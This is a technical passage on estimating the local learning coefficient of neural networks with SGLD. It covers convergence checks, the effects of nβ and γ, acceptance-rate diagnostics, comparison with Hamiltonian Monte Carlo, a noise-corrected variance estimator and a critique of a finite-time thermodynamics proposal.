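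Noise can easily hide differences this small. If the loss varies by about 1 nat between examples, a batch of 1,000 gives its mean to within about 0.03 nats, which corresponds to an error of 32 in the estimate. Averaging several chains and evaluating w* on the same batches as the chain both help.

If lengthening the run at the same η changes the estimate, the chain had not finished exploring. With η = 2×10⁻⁴, the estimate rises from 98.6 at 500 steps to 123.0 at 1,000 and 154 at 5,000, then levels off at 169.6 after 50,000. A perfect sampler would give 166.3, and the remaining difference is step-size and minibatch error. If the estimate falls instead, the chain may be drifting down a slope or moving into a more degenerate region.

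### The loss gradient, nβ and γ

**One control removes the loss gradient but keeps the injected noise and the localizing term.** If the average loss hardly changes, the chain is diffusing freely and the estimate measures how much the noise raises the loss. This happened with the full Pythia-1B model. In the invented network, removing the gradient raises the 500-step estimate from 98.6 to 2,955, so the loss clearly confines the chain. However, 2,855 of that comes from the 60 stiffest directions. The 1,000 shallowest contribute 4.8 without the gradient and 4.7 with it, so the chain diffuses freely along those even when the gradient is present. A large difference therefore rules out free diffusion only in the stiff directions. Repeating the control on one component at a time gives a more specific answer.

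Doubling nβ leaves an exponent unchanged but doubles a reading of the curvature trace. Halving η and doubling both the number of steps and the batch size at the same time keeps the other errors fixed. With these changes, the 500-step estimate rises by 28% and the 50,000-step estimate by 25%. Both increases are between 0% and 100%, which is typical of a count of directions above some curvature. The 50,000-step chain has converged to a value other than λ.

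An estimate that reflects the geometry can still drift slightly as nβ rises. For the loss u²v², where λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, Cai derives an exact formula for the finite-scale average. With γ = 1/4, it gives 0.43 at nβ = 10,000 and 0.45 at nβ = 1,000,000. An estimate that turns sharply negative as nβ rises suggests a nonzero gradient at w*, whose contribution grows as (nβ)². Computing the full-data gradient at w* checks this directly.

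If **doubling γ** has no effect on the estimate, the length of the run is keeping the chain local. If the estimate halves, the Gaussian penalty dominates the distribution and the loss barely affects it. Doubling γ lowers the 500-step estimate by 3% and the 50,000-step estimate by 17%, so γ starts to matter only in longer runs. At γ = 10,000, a perfect sampler would return 2.8, and doubling γ again would lower that to 1.5.

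Doubling nβ and γ together is another useful test. For a quadratic loss, the equilibrium value depends on nβ and γ only through their ratio, so if a converged estimate changes, the loss isn't quadratic over the region the chain covers. For instance, the contribution of a quartic direction depends on nβ/γ² and would fall. The table gives the results for both chains.

| Change | After 500 steps | After 50,000 steps |
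|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 169.6 |
| Twice as many steps | 123.0 | 169.6 |
| No loss gradient | 2,955 | 31,049 |
| nβ doubled | 126.2 | 211.8 |
| γ doubled | 95.9 | 140.3 |
| nβ and γ both doubled | 123.0 | 169.6 |

For the short chain, doubling both settings has exactly the same effect as running it twice as long, because every direction relaxes twice as fast.

### How far the network has moved

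**One test compares the chain's displacement with the size of the weights, and its predictions with those at w*.** Part of this test needs no new run, because the estimate divided by nβ is the average rise in loss. At the nβ of 30 common in language-model work, an estimate of 100 means the chain's loss is on average 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's. The estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models, described earlier, therefore come from networks that predict text much worse than the checkpoint does.

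Ji and colleagues measured how far weights can move before predictions change. For each of 33 components at each of the 154 checkpoints, they displaced that component alone with 256 draws of Gaussian noise. When the noise was 0.05 times the typical weight size, every draw stayed inside their prediction-preserving region for 98% of component-checkpoint pairs. The share was 88% at 0.1, 52% at 0.2 and 18% at 0.4. The choice of unit matters when comparing checkpoints, because weights grow during training. For seven components, they measured the Fisher trace in units of the final weights and of the current weights, and the two curves over training had a median rank correlation of only 0.60.

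In the invented network, a free weight spreads by 0.31 times the size of a typical weight in 500 steps, and the loss rises by 0.10 nats. After 50,000 steps, the spread is 1.0 times the size of a typical weight and the loss has risen by 0.17 nats. Running the chain to convergence at γ = 1 therefore moves every free weight by about its own size. This does no harm if the loss is exactly quadratic, but it probably would in a real network.

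A better choice is γ = 10 with 2,500 steps. The spread is 0.32 and the estimate is 87.8, which changes by less than 0.1 with further steps. This run covers about the same region as the 500-step chain, but the region is now determined by γ, which the user chose, and a perfect sampler would give nearly the same estimate (84.7). The estimate is a weighted count of the directions with curvature above roughly γ/(nβ) = 0.01.

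It is still far from 630. At γ = 10, a perfect sampler would come within 1% of λ only when nβ reached about 10 million. Keeping the minibatch error in the stiffest directions at 5% would then take batches of about 10 million examples.

### The advice of Lau and colleagues

The appendix of Lau and colleagues gives practical advice, based mainly on deep linear networks. It suggests checking that the loss trace is flat, but a slope large enough to matter can be too small to see. Over the last 50 steps of the 500-step chain, the loss rises by 0.004 nats, which is about the sampling error of a 50-step average. The 5,000-step chain rises by only 1% over its last tenth and is still 9% short. Doubling the run length is a more sensitive test than looking at the trace.

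They also write that too many steps waste time but don't reduce accuracy. That is true for a chain that has reached equilibrium in the intended region, but not where a flat valley leads to a more degenerate point, as in the example u²v⁴.

For chains that diverge or drift to lower loss, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, a smaller step and a longer run. But a γ of 1 had almost no effect in their short ResNet18 runs, and even a γ of 10 would need about a million steps to take effect at that step size. The effect of a given γ also depends on the network. A typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.02, so γ = 10 would eventually let a weight that the loss doesn't constrain spread to more than ten times that size.

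Their step-size diagnostic, the acceptance rate described earlier, comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which rejects some steps to correct for their size. With U(w) = nβ·L_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², the probability of accepting a step from w to w′ is

min{ 1, exp(U(w) − U(w′)) · q(w | w′) / q(w′ | w) },

q(w′ | w) ∝ exp( −‖w′ − w + (η/2)·∇U(w)‖² / (2η) ).

Their printed version uses a different step-size convention from their sampler and omits a minus sign and the localizing term. An average below their target of 0.90 to 0.95 calls for a smaller η, although they recommend a larger one.

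Used correctly, the diagnostic works well for the invented network. With full gradients, acceptance is about 0.85 at the original step size and 0.94 after halving it. However, acceptance is 0.94 for chains of both 500 and 50,000 steps, even though their estimates are 98.6 and 169.6 respectively, because the shallow directions barely affect it.

The target range for acceptance also becomes stricter as networks grow. With a hundred times as many stiff directions, acceptance at the same step size would drop to about 0.68, even though the relative error in the estimate would be no larger. Restoring it to 0.94 would require a step size 4.6 times smaller, and so 4.6 times as many steps to cover the same sampling time.

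### Comparing with an exact sampler

In a small model, the user can replace SGLD with a method that has no step-size or minibatch bias. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the parameters a random momentum, follows their motion over the loss surface, and accepts or rejects the endpoint. The No-U-Turn sampler is a version that sets the length of each path automatically. Both methods can still explore too slowly, so they need convergence checks. Once converged, they return the finite-scale average (166 or 85 for the invented network, depending on γ) rather than λ.

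*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* uses the No-U-Turn sampler on a network trained to solve a heat equation, with the squared error in the equation as the loss. The sampler uses the full gradient on 256 fixed points. With γ = 1, the estimate was about 9.5 across three batch sizes, two learning rates and several random seeds. The network is small. The paper describes two hidden layers of 50 units but reports 20,601 parameters, which fits three hidden layers of 100 units.

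The paper's most useful check is effectively a large change in nβ. Its likelihood divides the squared error by 2σ², so lowering σ from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as raising nβ a hundredfold. The estimates rose only slightly, so they behaved much more like an exponent than a curvature trace. At σ = 0.01 they were often negative, probably because the trained parameters are not an exact minimum and the higher effective nβ magnifies the discrepancy. The paper includes no SGLD runs, so it doesn't show whether a short chain would have given 9.5.

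The software package *lambda_hat*, by the GitHub user danmackinlay, aims to compare SGLD directly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by running both on the same networks of up to about 100,000 parameters. The project treats the Hamiltonian result as the true coefficient, which is too strong for a measurement at finite nβ and γ, but the comparison would be a good test of the SGLD chain. The package's description does not report any results.

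### Using the variance of the loss

The variance-based estimator mentioned earlier does not need the loss at w* as a baseline. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, defines it as

λ̂_V = (nβ)² · Var(L_n).

Adding a constant to the loss shifts every value equally and leaves the variance unchanged.

Imai tested the estimator with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, for which λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the average estimate was 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000. The standard deviation stayed near 0.14. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, restate that the theoretical error is of order 1/√(log n), so improvement should be slow.

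At equilibrium, the mean and variance of the loss come from the first and second derivatives of log Z with respect to nβ, where Z is the normalising integral. The two estimators are therefore related by

λ̂_V = λ̂ − dλ̂/d(log nβ).

The gap between the mean-based and variance-based estimates is the rate at which the usual, mean-based estimate changes with log nβ, so a single converged chain can replace the test that doubles nβ. For the invented network at γ = 1, a perfect sampler gives 166.3 from the mean and 116.7 from the variance, so neither value is an exponent. On a slope, the gap is misleading because the slope lowers the mean-based estimate and raises the variance-based one.

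Minibatch noise adds to the variance too, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies it. Cai corrects for this by evaluating each retained state on N fresh batches. The spread among those N losses measures the noise at that state. If s_t² is their sample variance at step t and L̄_t their mean, the corrected estimate is

(nβ)² · [ variance of L̄_t along the chain − average of s_t²/N ].

For a given path, the corrected estimate is unbiased for the variance of the noiseless loss, whether or not the chain has converged, provided the evaluation batches are independent of those that drive the chain. In a test on the loss u², where λ = 1/2, Cai added artificial noise and got 6.83 without the correction and 0.58 with it. The value for a chain with the step size used is 0.55. A simpler fix, using the lowest loss seen along the chain as the baseline for the mean, gave 11.0, because the minimum of many noisy values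 is too low.

In Cai's image classifiers, evaluation noise made up 55% of the raw estimate at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100. Removing it reversed the trend between epochs 40 and 100. The raw estimate fell in every network, from 801 to 559 on average, while the corrected estimate rose from 180 to 228. The corrected curves reached their lowest points between epochs 37 and 49. They fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and localization width described earlier, and the exception was at the largest width.

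The correction needed 512 batches of 64 for each state, or 32,768 examples. Cai could have computed the loss exactly, with no noise to remove, by using all 60,000 training examples, which is less than twice as many. The method makes more sense for datasets too large to evaluate in full.

The late rise is also not clearly geometric. When Cai used the gradient at the checkpoint to subtract the part of the loss that changes linearly with position, the rise mostly disappeared. It remained in two of five networks at the main width and in one of the other 15 combinations. Cai therefore treats the curve as a diagnostic at a stated scale, not as a learning coefficient.

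The tests above support that caution. The epoch-40 estimate grew from 65 to 840 as the localization width increased eightfold. An exponent would have stayed nearly constant. At the main width, the chain moved weights by about their typical size, which is twice the limit set by Ji and colleagues. Cai also ties the width to the size of the weights, so weight growth alone could raise the estimate late in training.

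The correction fixes the loss measurement at each state but doesn't change which states the chain visits. Step-size error, noise in the chain's own gradients, incomplete exploration and slopes all remain. Cai's runs on u²v² separate these problems from evaluation noise because one set of estimates uses the exact loss. The equilibrium value was 0.43. After 100,000 steps, the mean-based estimate was 0.40 at the chosen step size, 0.30 at one-fiftieth of that size and 0.52 at ten times that size.

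### Can finite-time thermodynamics correct a short chain?

One might instead accept that the chain is out of equilibrium and correct for it. Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, replaces the equilibrium posterior with the distribution of parameters that an algorithm reaches in a limited time. The proposal writes the density of the endpoint as

q_R(w) ∝ exp(−n·L_R(w)) · φ_R(w),

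where R stands for the algorithm and its time limit, L_R is an "effective loss" and φ_R is a smooth positive factor. If L_R is analytic, Watanabe's theory applies to it and gives a coefficient λ_R that depends on R. Ohzeki says that the construction is not a theorem for arbitrary learning dynamics, and the paper has no experiments.

The proposal cannot turn a short-chain estimate into λ. The new coefficient describes the distribution the chain produced, so it reflects the chain's failure to converge. The formula for estimating it averages L_R instead of the training loss. Computing L_R would require the probability density of the chain's endpoint in a space of thousands or millions of dimensions.

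Along a flat direction, a chain started at w* has a Gaussian distribution after any finite time, so its negative log density is quadratic. The direction contributes 1/2 if L_R includes this quadratic term, and zero, as in the true loss, if φ_R includes it instead. At a fixed n, the definition allows either. Ohzeki suggests estimating λ_R by applying the usual methods to parameters drawn from the endpoint distribution, but gives no procedure for removing the effect of a short run. A user whose estimate still changes with the number of steps therefore has to run the chain for longer, or raise γ until the chain converges within the steps available and report the result at that scale.
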